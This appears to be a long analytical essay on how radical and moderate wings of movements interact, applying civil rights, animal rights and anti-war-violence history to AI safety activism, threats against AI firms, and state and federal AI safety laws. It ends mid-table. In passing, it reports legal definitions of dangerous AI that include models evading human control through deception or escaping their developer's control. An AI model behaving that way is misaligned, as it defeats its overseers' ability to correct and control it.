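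In May 1929 the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to support only projects that its board members sponsored. A committee proposed spending about $300,000 on Black Americans' rights, including $10,000 to fight lynching, the smallest item in the budget. A $100,000 plan in 1930 dropped the money for fighting racial violence.

Francis reconstructs the pressure on the NAACP from letters in both organisations' archives. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was holding up the revised proposal. White asked for advice from James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who was also the fund's only Black director. Johnson replied that Ernst wanted the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours". White eventually sent Ernst a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions and said he had "no pride of authorship".

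The fund's board voted six to five to approve the plan, which would pay for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. The Depression then reduced the fund's assets, and in 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, had only $10,000 to work with and chose to concentrate on education. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Francis also coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the board's main concern every year until 1931, after which education took up much more of its time.

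Other scholars think the NAACP strategically chose an issue that it cared about and could get money for. Francis accepts that the organisation needed the money but thinks this account ignores how little power its Black leaders had over white funders. The letters are good evidence that the fund would not pay for a campaign against lynching. They are weaker evidence that the fund imposed education in particular, because the approved plan covered four subjects and the NAACP's lawyer made the final choice. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept lobbying Congress for an anti-lynching law.

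The Garland Fund's directors were radicals themselves and were not trying to protect anyone from radicals, so this was not a radical flank effect. It does show that a sympathetic donor can redirect a group, and a donor to AI campaign groups could do the same. The case also weakens the reading of Haines's data that militancy led foundations to prefer moderates. In the 1920s, the Garland Fund was the only foundation supporting the NAACP, while the Urban League already had grants from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie. Foundations therefore preferred the most moderate group four decades before Black Power, and militancy can at most explain why they gave so much more in the 1960s.

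Ford tried to change radical groups' methods directly. A 1967 strategy paper proposed helping CORE and the SCLC with "fashioning rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. That year Ford gave CORE's Cleveland chapter $475,000, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. Months later Carl Stokes became the first Black mayor of a major American city, and opponents accused Ford of swinging the election. Members of Congress questioned Bundy about the grant in 1969. Ford made no further grants to CORE or the SCLC, and by 1970 it was concentrating on civil rights lawsuits and minority businesses. Its staff hoped this would make protest less necessary.

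### Why an authority might give way

Radicals may strengthen moderates' bargaining power as well as their finances. An authority that wants disruption to end can give the moderates part of what they ask for. Some protesters are then satisfied and go home, leaving the radicals isolated and easier to police. In Selma in 1965, Malcolm X said he had come to make King's job easier. If white people realised what the alternative was, he said, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King".

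The political scientist Devashree Gupta set out conditions for such a deal, and Rooney's bachelor's thesis, *Harmony in Discord* (2024), applies them to the civil rights movement. The movement must contain separate groups, the authority must recognise the difference between them, and the moderates must be willing and able to distance themselves from the radicals. If these conditions are met, the outcome depends on how vulnerable the authority is and how much it would lose by conceding.

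The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an authority loses D from disruption. Conceding to the moderates would lose it C but remove a share s of the disruption, so it concedes when s × D exceeds C. If D = 100 and C = 40, the authority concedes at s = 0.6, because it avoids losing 60 by accepting a loss of 40. At s = 0.3 it would avoid losing only 30, so it refuses.

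The authority may also be able to repress the whole movement at a cost of R. If repression ends all the disruption, the authority can compare the total cost of each option.

| Option | Total cost | Cost when s = 0.6 | Cost when s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | D | 100 | 100 |
| Concede to moderates | C + (1 − s) × D | 80 | 110 |
| Repress everyone | R | R | R |

The authority represses if its cost of repression, R, is below 80 when s = 0.6, or below 100 when s = 0.3. At R = 90, it would therefore concede in the first case and repress in the second. Moderates are safer when they can convince the authority that a deal with them would calm most of the movement.

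In the model, radicals could also spoil a deal. If s stays at 0.6 and R at 90, but the radicals raise the cost of disruption from 100 to 150, conceding costs 100 in total because 40% of the larger disruption continues. That is more than R, so the authority represses instead. Repressing a larger movement would probably cost more, but violence can lower that cost because outsiders object less to force used against armed people.

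Repression can also backfire. When South African police killed at least 176 students in Soweto in 1976, they outraged many white South Africans and strengthened the case for sanctions. If repression increases disruption, the authority would have done better to do nothing. The model also leaves out the future, when an authority that has given way once may face more disruption because people saw it work.

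When the model is applied to AI, blockades give lawmakers little reason to bargain. A few people locking OpenAI's doors do almost no harm to a legislature, so D is small, and a bill on accident reporting would not satisfy a group that wants a permanent ban, so s is small too. A strong warning might give lawmakers more reason to bargain without any disruption. If it convinces them that voters will blame them for a disaster, doing nothing becomes riskier for them, and a modest bill with few downsides for them may then seem worth passing.

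Haines thought the civil rights laws were concessions of this kind. He pointed out that Congress passed four major laws in 1964 and 1965, on civil rights, poverty, schools and voting, during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual, legal methods. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protection for Black voters. In Morgan's summary, officials who could choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones.

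Only some of the radicals were active early enough to have influenced the four laws. Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the Black Panther Party in 1966, after Congress had passed all four, so the Panthers cannot have helped to win them. This is a problem for Rooney, who uses the Panthers as the radical flank and the NAACP as the moderates. Malcolm X and the Black Muslims were active early enough, but so were King's marchers, who also caused a great deal of disruption.

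Cooperation between groups may therefore have done more to win the laws than fear of the most radical ones. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a report by a group that monitors philanthropy, credits the movement's leadership mostly to four nonprofit organisations with a "sometimes tense yet effective division of labor". Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* found that Black civil rights organisations were more likely to get the policies they wanted when their tactics were more varied. Variety could help because radicals frighten officials, or because lawyers, lobbyists and marchers each do something the others cannot.

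In the model's terms, a movement can also raise D by hurting businesses that officials listen to, rather than the government itself. In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, Banerjee, Young and Schwartz studied how the federal government distributed War on Poverty money in the South between 1965 and 1968. They argue that disrupting the movement's opponents in business was an effective way to influence policy.

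### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Studies of individual movements cannot show how often radicals help, because researchers may pick movements in which radicals seemed to help. The sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that less militant groups did no better when more militant groups were pursuing the same interests. To study the effect of armed groups, Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its aims within a year of its peak.

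| Armed group alongside the campaign | Campaigns | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Separate group in the same country | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Armed wing inside the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Campaigns with any armed group succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those without one, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap for armed wings inside the movement was larger but statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Chenoweth and Schock then ran ten analyses with different controls for factors such as population, democracy and state power. The estimated effect of an armed group was negative every time but never statistically significant. They found no sign of a general benefit and too little evidence to establish harm.

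Armed groups may hurt peaceful campaigns by discouraging people from taking part. Holding population constant, peaceful campaigns with an armed group beside them averaged about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. When Chenoweth and Schock accounted for participation, the estimated disadvantage of having an armed group shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3, although they had participation figures for only 80 campaigns. The direction of causation is uncertain, because small campaigns may turn to violence to make up for their lack of numbers.

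These campaigns are a hard test for the bargaining model. They asked rulers to surrender power or territory, so C, the ruler's loss from conceding, was very large, and a ruler would rarely accept it just to end unrest. Chenoweth and Schock deliberately excluded reform movements, which usually ask for less, so their findings leave open that an armed group might help reformers win a smaller concession. They also criticise Haines for treating money as a measure of success, since a movement can raise more money and still lose politically.

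The bargaining model requires armed groups to create a crisis that ends in the peaceful movement's favour. This did not happen in any of the four campaigns examined more closely, and in all four the government responded with widespread repression.

The Philippines came closest to a deal with moderates. Communist guerrillas had fought the dictator Ferdinand Marcos since 1969, and mass peaceful protest began in 1983 after the opposition leader Benigno Aquino was murdered. The guerrillas probably made the peaceful opposition more acceptable to the Filipino elite and to the United States, which eventually abandoned Marcos. But the crisis that removed Marcos in 1986 came from corruption, economic decline and protests by millions of unarmed people. Chenoweth and Schock judged that the guerrillas' good and bad effects may have cancelled out.

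Burma's protesters had no powerful foreign ally to win over in 1988. Armed rebels had been fighting in the countryside for decades, and the military government used them to justify attacking unarmed crowds in the cities. After the crackdown some students joined the rebels, which further weakened the peaceful movement.

Violence did the most damage in South Africa in the 1950s and early 1960s. The African National Congress (ANC) organised mass defiance of the apartheid laws in 1952, and its membership grew from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots that its leaders condemned gave the government a reason for harsher laws. After the ANC formed an armed wing in the early 1960s, the government imprisoned the wing's entire high command, and by 1964 civil resistance had stopped.

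In the 1980s the armed struggle against apartheid seems to have slightly helped the peaceful one. Armed activists built underground networks that later carried resources to the townships, and their attacks raised morale. The ANC mostly attacked buildings and other facilities and avoided white civilians, which probably helped it keep foreign support. But strikes, boycotts and the flight of foreign capital did the most to make apartheid costly for the government.

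## How radicals can damage a cause

Radicals may leave a cause worse off than if they had done nothing. Voters who see disorder may turn to politicians who promise to end it. Police and companies may respond with surveillance and arrests that also affect peaceful campaigners. Opponents may blame moderates for violence that the moderates condemned. Much of the evidence about voters comes from American protests in the 1960s, while a British animal rights campaign shows how a crackdown can spread. AI campaigners have had to consider these risks since a founder of Stop AI allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff in November 2025.

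### How voters reacted to violence in the 1960s

While foundations were giving more to moderate civil rights groups, many white voters were moving away from the party that had backed those groups. In 1964 they had helped elect Lyndon Johnson, who championed civil rights, by a very large margin. Four years later, Richard Nixon won on a promise of law and order. In a 2020 study, the political scientist Omar Wasow tested whether the protests themselves helped cause the shift.

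Wasow compared how the Democratic share of the vote changed across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972 in counties exposed to protest and in similar counties that were not. He counted a county as exposed if Black activists had held a protest within 100 miles during the two years before an election, leaving out the smallest protests. Because he followed the same counties over time, lasting differences between them could not produce the result. Many of his estimates use only counties that were at least 90% white, where the vote mostly reflects white voters.

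Peaceful protests raised the Democratic share in these counties by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and method.

Violence may have broken out mainly in places where voters were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used the weather in April 1968, when 137 protests turned violent after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors, and a wet week in April has no obvious connection with how a county votes in November, so rainfall affected where riots happened in a roughly random way. Using only the differences in violence that rainfall could predict, Wasow estimated that the riots lowered the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in nearby white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when there were few riots, had no detectable relationship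 with the vote.

A more conventional comparison of the same riots gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rain falls on whole regions at once, and the regions that stayed dry that week may have differed in other ways that affected the November vote.

Wasow used a figure of about two points to simulate the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had been the Civil Rights Act's lead author, won about 75% of the simulations. Wasow assumed that all the votes Humphrey regained came from Nixon, although the segregationist George Wallace was also running.

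Newspaper coverage probably caused much of the effect, since few people saw a protest themselves. Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines and found that mentions of civil rights rose and fell with peaceful protest, and mentions of riots with violent protest. He also compared articles about 500 randomly chosen protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about peaceful protests, and "shot" about three times as common in articles about violent ones. The papers still wrote about rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, but they wrote about disorder when protesters were violent, even if the police had held back.

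These results may not apply to other periods. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had also found that violent protest in Los Angeles made voters more favourable to certain education measures. Wasow studied a period with more than 750 violent protests and accepts that a smaller number might have had a different effect, or none. The AI movement has had a handful of incidents, apparently by people acting alone. Wasow's work therefore gives good reason to expect voters to punish a cause for sustained violence, but much weaker reason to expect this after one attack.

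### How a crackdown spreads to lawful protest

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal testing. In *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, Ellefsen and Busher (2020) reconstructed its history from documents, criminal trials and interviews, including 20 with activists, most of whom had been to prison.

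SHAC's open wing, SHAC UK, held demonstrations, researched the firms and shareholders connected with Huntingdon, and passed the details to supporters. Its secret wing consisted of underground groups that used such information to choose targets. Some activists burned cars in people's driveways, threw bricks through windows and threatened to harm children. More than 250 companies cut their ties with Huntingdon during the campaign, and in 2001 Huntingdon came within hours of bankruptcy before the Bank of England stepped in.

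The government, under pressure from industry, then gave police and prosecutors wider powers. In May 2007, 700 officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested SHAC UK's founders and 27 other people. Prosecutors charged 15 of those arrested with conspiracy to blackmail, which carried a sentence of up to 14 years. *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC* (Ellefsen, 2016) includes the removal of leaders and their long imprisonment among the kinds of legal repression that ended the campaign. Lawful and unlawful protests both declined from 2006, and SHAC closed in 2014.

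Repression also made some activists more extreme. One former organiser told Ellefsen and Busher that the harder the authorities cracked down on the open campaign, the more frequent and serious the secret actions became. Another said activists reasoned that if shouting outside the laboratory led to arrest, they "may as well resort to more militant actions". In a later article, *The Unintended Consequences*, Ellefsen (2021) concluded that escalating repression had made matters worse for the people SHAC was targeting and had a "chilling effect" on lawful protest.

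The wider animal rights movement suffered too. In 2004 activists from outside SHAC dug up the remains of a farm owner's mother-in-law to make the farm stop breeding guinea pigs for experiments. The owners gave in, but the public was disgusted with SHAC as well. By its last years SHAC was isolated, and nonviolent animal rights groups were criticising it heavily.

SHAC UK was hardly moderate. It organised intimidating protests outside people's homes, and some of its members took part in underground actions. PauseAI requires its members to obey the law, so what happened to SHAC UK is a poor guide to what would happen to PauseAI. The case is better evidence that a crackdown can reduce lawful protest while pushing a few people towards worse crimes.

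### Threats and attacks over AI

Until late 2025, Stop AI's members broke the law openly and accepted arrest. They blocked OpenAI's doors, and Reichstadter, one of the founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Goldman reported that in November 2025 a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

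Just before 4 a.m. on 21 November, Reichstadter's co-founder Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Techdirt, drawing on Wired's reporting, said the company had sent staff an alert about a Stop AI activist, whom the group later identified as Kirchner. He had allegedly expressed interest in physically harming employees and might have tried to acquire weapons. A member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

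In early December the authorities jailed Reichstadter on a separate matter, for allegedly disobeying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI later said that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's San Francisco home, and prosecutors have accused a 20-year-old man from Texas. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he also told security guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

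The man faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

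Violent threats against AI companies were rising by July and had begun to cause security incidents, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activists and that it listed activism as a "global threat".

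Companies that receive threats have good reason to watch for more, but "activism" also includes marching and writing to legislators. If lawful campaigners think a company is watching them, some may stop taking part, as some did when the authorities pursued SHAC. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether the firebombing prompted Anthropic's reported plan.

Peaceful protest and nonviolent lawbreaking continued, including the students' occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August. On 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures.

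### Who is to blame

Some critics partly blame people who warn of catastrophe for the violence. A Techdirt piece blamed "doomer" rhetoric for the alleged threat to OpenAI's staff. Weiss-Blatt, who had made a similar argument about Yudkowsky, pointed to a 2024 documentary in which PauseAI US's leader, Elmore, urges activists to recognise how soon extinction might come. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but "is raising the stakes about doom". She also said there had been warning signs all along, including the lockdown at OpenAI.

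Research on extremism offers limited support for this view. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. People who already favour violence may also be more fearful, so the association does not show that the fear came first. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction. Abrams traces modern anti-technology extremism to Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy industrial society because he thought humans were unsuited to it.

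Other experts blame the way the AI industry talks about AI. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. Someone who believes that AI will take their job, and that no vote or protest can prevent it, may see little point in lawful politics. Lubrano, the extremism researcher, similarly said that the Luddites, who were English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machines.

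Both explanations could be partly right. A warning of extinction may give someone a motive for violence, while talk of inevitability may convince them that peaceful methods are useless. AI company leaders sometimes say both that the technology could be catastrophic and that somebody will build it anyway. But nobody has measured how much either message contributes to violence. If the Texan's lawyer is right about his psychosis, neither may explain much of what he allegedly did.

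Campaigners quickly distanced themselves from the violence. PauseAI US acknowledged that it had held a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he founded Stop AI, and said that its message to the companies was moral, "never a threat". After the firebombing, Elmore stressed that the public server where the accused had posted was separate from PauseAI US's organising channels. One of the accused's messages, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

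The moderates condemned the attack, but it still hurt them. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and then had to answer questions about it. She told Goldman that the group had been "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members feared that people would associate them with the attack. She thought nonviolent organising now mattered more, "to give people something other than violence to do".

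The history of SHAC gives Sizemore's argument some support. Some British animal rights activists had sent letter bombs in the 1980s and 1990s. But when SHAC's open campaign began to succeed, underground activists joined in and adopted milder methods for a time. Ellefsen and Busher think the early victories persuaded activists that more serious violence was unnecessary.

### Can moderates keep their distance?

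In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that AI safety organisations should not try to create a popular movement. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates when outsiders see a clear difference between them. He thinks AI safety cannot meet that condition, because the protesters and the policy experts are likely to share donors, and some institutions now train people for both kinds of work. His example is MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety and had started steering some of them into movement-building.

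Leicht adds that few people outside a small circle of experts know AI safety well. Protests get more press attention than policy papers, so they could shape what everyone else thinks AI safety is. Opponents would then use the protesters' mistakes against the experts. He says Trump administration officials were already watching how AI safety money reached policy groups, and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main donors.

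The Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns on AI policy, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. Such funding can become a political problem, as it did when members of Congress questioned the Ford Foundation's president about the foundation's grant to CORE's Cleveland chapter.

But PauseAI forbids lawbreaking, so its funding does not connect policy groups to Stop AI's blockades, let alone to a firebombing. Leicht's argument depends on whether outsiders notice these differences. If they do, moderates can share a donor with PauseAI without being blamed for what others do. If outsiders group together everyone who fears extinction, they will connect moderates to the violence with or without a shared donor. None of the experiments on radical flanks varied who funded whom, so they cannot show how much shared funding matters.

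Leicht also thinks that organised protest could make existing public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he attributes the vote to opposition that the senators took to be genuine. If donors had spent the previous months building a movement, supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as the work of paid groups.

Movements also find it hard to change their demands, but useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement built in 2023 around stopping at GPT-4's level would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can cite the number of deaths to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits, but AI campaigners have no such measure for the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a broad AI movement to drift towards jobs, inequality or general hostility to technology companies. He prefers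 narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

PauseAI bases its case for a mass movement on politicians' incentives. In 2026 it described how Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. PauseAI concluded that a good briefing achieves little if a politician's voters never raise the subject. It thinks even unpolished letters can help because politicians look at how many people care enough to write.

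PauseAI uses a scheme by the activist Bill Moyer to explain how protesters and experts can work towards the same end. Moyer held that movements need ordinary citizens who understand the problem, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force an issue onto the agenda, and "change agents" who organise the public. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent, and says it will not ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. It can also withdraw a local chapter's right to use its name, a power meant to prevent the drift that Leicht fears.

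These rules give PauseAI some control over its chapters, but none over outsiders such as the man accused of the firebombing. Even sympathetic readers can struggle to treat the organisations separately. When PauseAI asked for donations and described PauseAI US as a distinct entity, one reader objected that nobody could assess either without looking at the other. In its list of risks, PauseAI says that an association with violence could destroy its legitimacy, and that it could repair the damage only by acting fast.

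PauseAI has a better answer to the suggestion that funders are manufacturing the movement. Leicht called the push for a movement well funded, but PauseAI said in 2026 that it had operated in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023.

Other supporters of a mass movement argue that moderation has already failed. They cite SB 1047, a fairly modest Californian safety bill that AI companies opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. If companies fight even modest proposals, they reason, moderates lose little by appearing beside people who demand more. But legislators and voters who were open to a modest bill might not be open to one they associate with extremists. Some of the same supporters doubt that protest backfires unless it is violent or destructive, but in the French climate experiment, occupying an office building also reduced support.

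### After April 2026

Legislators do not seem to have dropped AI safety bills after the firebombing, and the public does not seem to have become less worried about AI. Both might have happened if the attack had seriously damaged the cause. States continued to adopt AI safety laws that summer, including one that Illinois enacted in July. In September Krištopaitytė put the share of Americans who worry about AI at 52%, and in November GNET described public opinion of the technology as souring.

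The attack may still have done harm that is not visible in these facts. Some bills were already under way, and they might have been stronger or passed more easily without the attack. People can also worry more about AI while trusting AI campaigners less, and a single poll figure cannot show a trend in either. Other events were also affecting opinion and policy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the US Department of War over military uses of its models, the company's Mythos model caused alarm, and Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical to AI. Repression can also take years to build, as it did against SHAC.

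Wasow could compare hundreds of counties that were close to violence with others that were not. The attack on Altman's home was national news, so there is no obvious group of Americans who were not exposed to it. A survey that happened to be under way on 10 April would offer a better test. If it asked about AI campaigners and particular bills as well as about AI, researchers could compare people who answered just before the attack with similar people who answered just after it. This would still measure only the first reaction.

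## How strong warnings about AI reached legislation

An extreme demand can fail and still change what other people propose. In 2023 campaigners asked for a pause in AI training, and no government imposed one. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws intended to prevent AI catastrophes, and Congress is considering several bills. The warnings may have helped produce these laws, but legislators were also reacting to AI accidents, fears about jobs, harm to children and local anger over data centres.

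### How a losing demand can shift a debate

In 2012 the American climate activist Bill McKibben wrote in *Rolling Stone* that the fossil fuel industry was "Public Enemy Number One". His group, 350.org, then urged universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Few institutions did, and the companies' share prices hardly moved. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman of the University of Michigan thought the campaign might have influenced the climate debate instead, and in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019) they measured how it had changed the terms other people used.

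The researchers wrote in The Conversation that they had used software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. Coverage of divestment grew quickly, and previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax also got more attention. McKibben's position reappeared in milder language as business publications, including *The Economist* and Bloomberg, began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning investments that would lose their value if fossil fuels had to stay in the ground. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were now making a version of the student activists' argument.

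McKibben's moral attack drew attention to the industry, and people with more standing in business then restated it as a question of financial risk. Schifeling and Hoffman call this a radical flank effect. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, had similarly joked that the demands of David Brower, an outspoken conservationist, made it easy for everyone else to sound reasonable.

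The effect seems to have limits. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, with its calls to "shred capitalism", had far less influence on the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that a position can be too extreme for the mainstream to pick up. Comparing one campaign with one book is weak evidence for this, since 350.org also had thousands of students working for it.

Other events may explain some of the change in vocabulary. The think tank Carbon Tracker had published a report on "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben's article used its figures, so the technical version came before the radical one. Governments were also preparing for the Paris climate conference of December 2015, which would have increased coverage of carbon budgets anyway. The United States still has no national carbon tax, so a change in what newspapers discuss may not lead to a change in the law.

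The study measured something different from the experiments on animal rights and climate groups, which found that radical demands did little to raise support for moderates. A newspaper reader can start to think seriously about a carbon tax without feeling warmer towards the groups that want one.

### From a pause to a reporting rule

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also called for more ordinary policies, including new regulators, government tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters, outside audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. No leading company paused, and the ordinary policies have since made much more progress than the pause.

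The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no policy, people who would have disagreed about any particular law could easily sign it, but it was also hard to judge later whether a government had followed it.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, several times what was used to train GPT-4. They also had to share the results of their safety tests and report large computing clusters. These requirements were close to the tracking that the pause letter's signatories had asked for. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade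 human control through deception, which AI safety researchers had long worried about. But the order still let companies train any model, as long as they reported it.

The warnings were only one influence on the order. Much of it concerned fraud, discrimination, workers and government use of AI, and leading companies had already promised the White House in July to test their models. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the president had seen fake images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice. Reed also said Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his concerns.

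Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting rule after less than 15 months.

Campaigners were more directly involved in California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

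California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of several large AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, because a small, specialised model could do as much harm. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to advise it.

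### What the states enacted

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or a way to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

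The new law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for much the same. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Of all the requests from people who warn about AI, this one has probably come closest to being met in full.

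Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the weaker SB 53, as the theory of radical flank effects would predict, but this doesn't show that the first bill made the second look reasonable. He would probably have been more willing to sign a weaker bill even if SB 1047 had never existed. SB 53 also drew on a report by experts he had appointed, and by 2025 Trump had repealed the federal rules that might have made a state law seem unnecessary. Showing a flank effect would require evidence that Newsom, or legislators who changed their votes, compared the two bills.

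New York's RAISE Act was weakened somewhat before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law. Companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

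Illinois then went further than either state. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits.

None of these laws mentions a plan to prevent extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model helping someone make weapons, committing crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Extinction would qualify, and so would a large industrial accident. A legislator who finds the idea of extinction absurd can still vote for a law about incidents on that scale, much as an insurer with no interest in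 McKibben's politics could worry about stranded assets.

Moderate bills can also fail. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a mild frontier AI bill from Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that asked companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator and will join that chamber himself. In Utah, the White House's opposition seems to have mattered more than anything campaigners did to make the bill look moderate.

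### Congress and the employees' letter

In early June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) noted that it came days after Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In 2025 the administration's allies had failed to get a ten-year block through Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explained that the two sponsors hoped to make a shorter block acceptable by pairing it with mandatory transparency and audits.

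The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and, according to Capitol Releases, narrowed its effect on state laws. On 23 July they introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The act would give larger developers more duties, and each tier of developers would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
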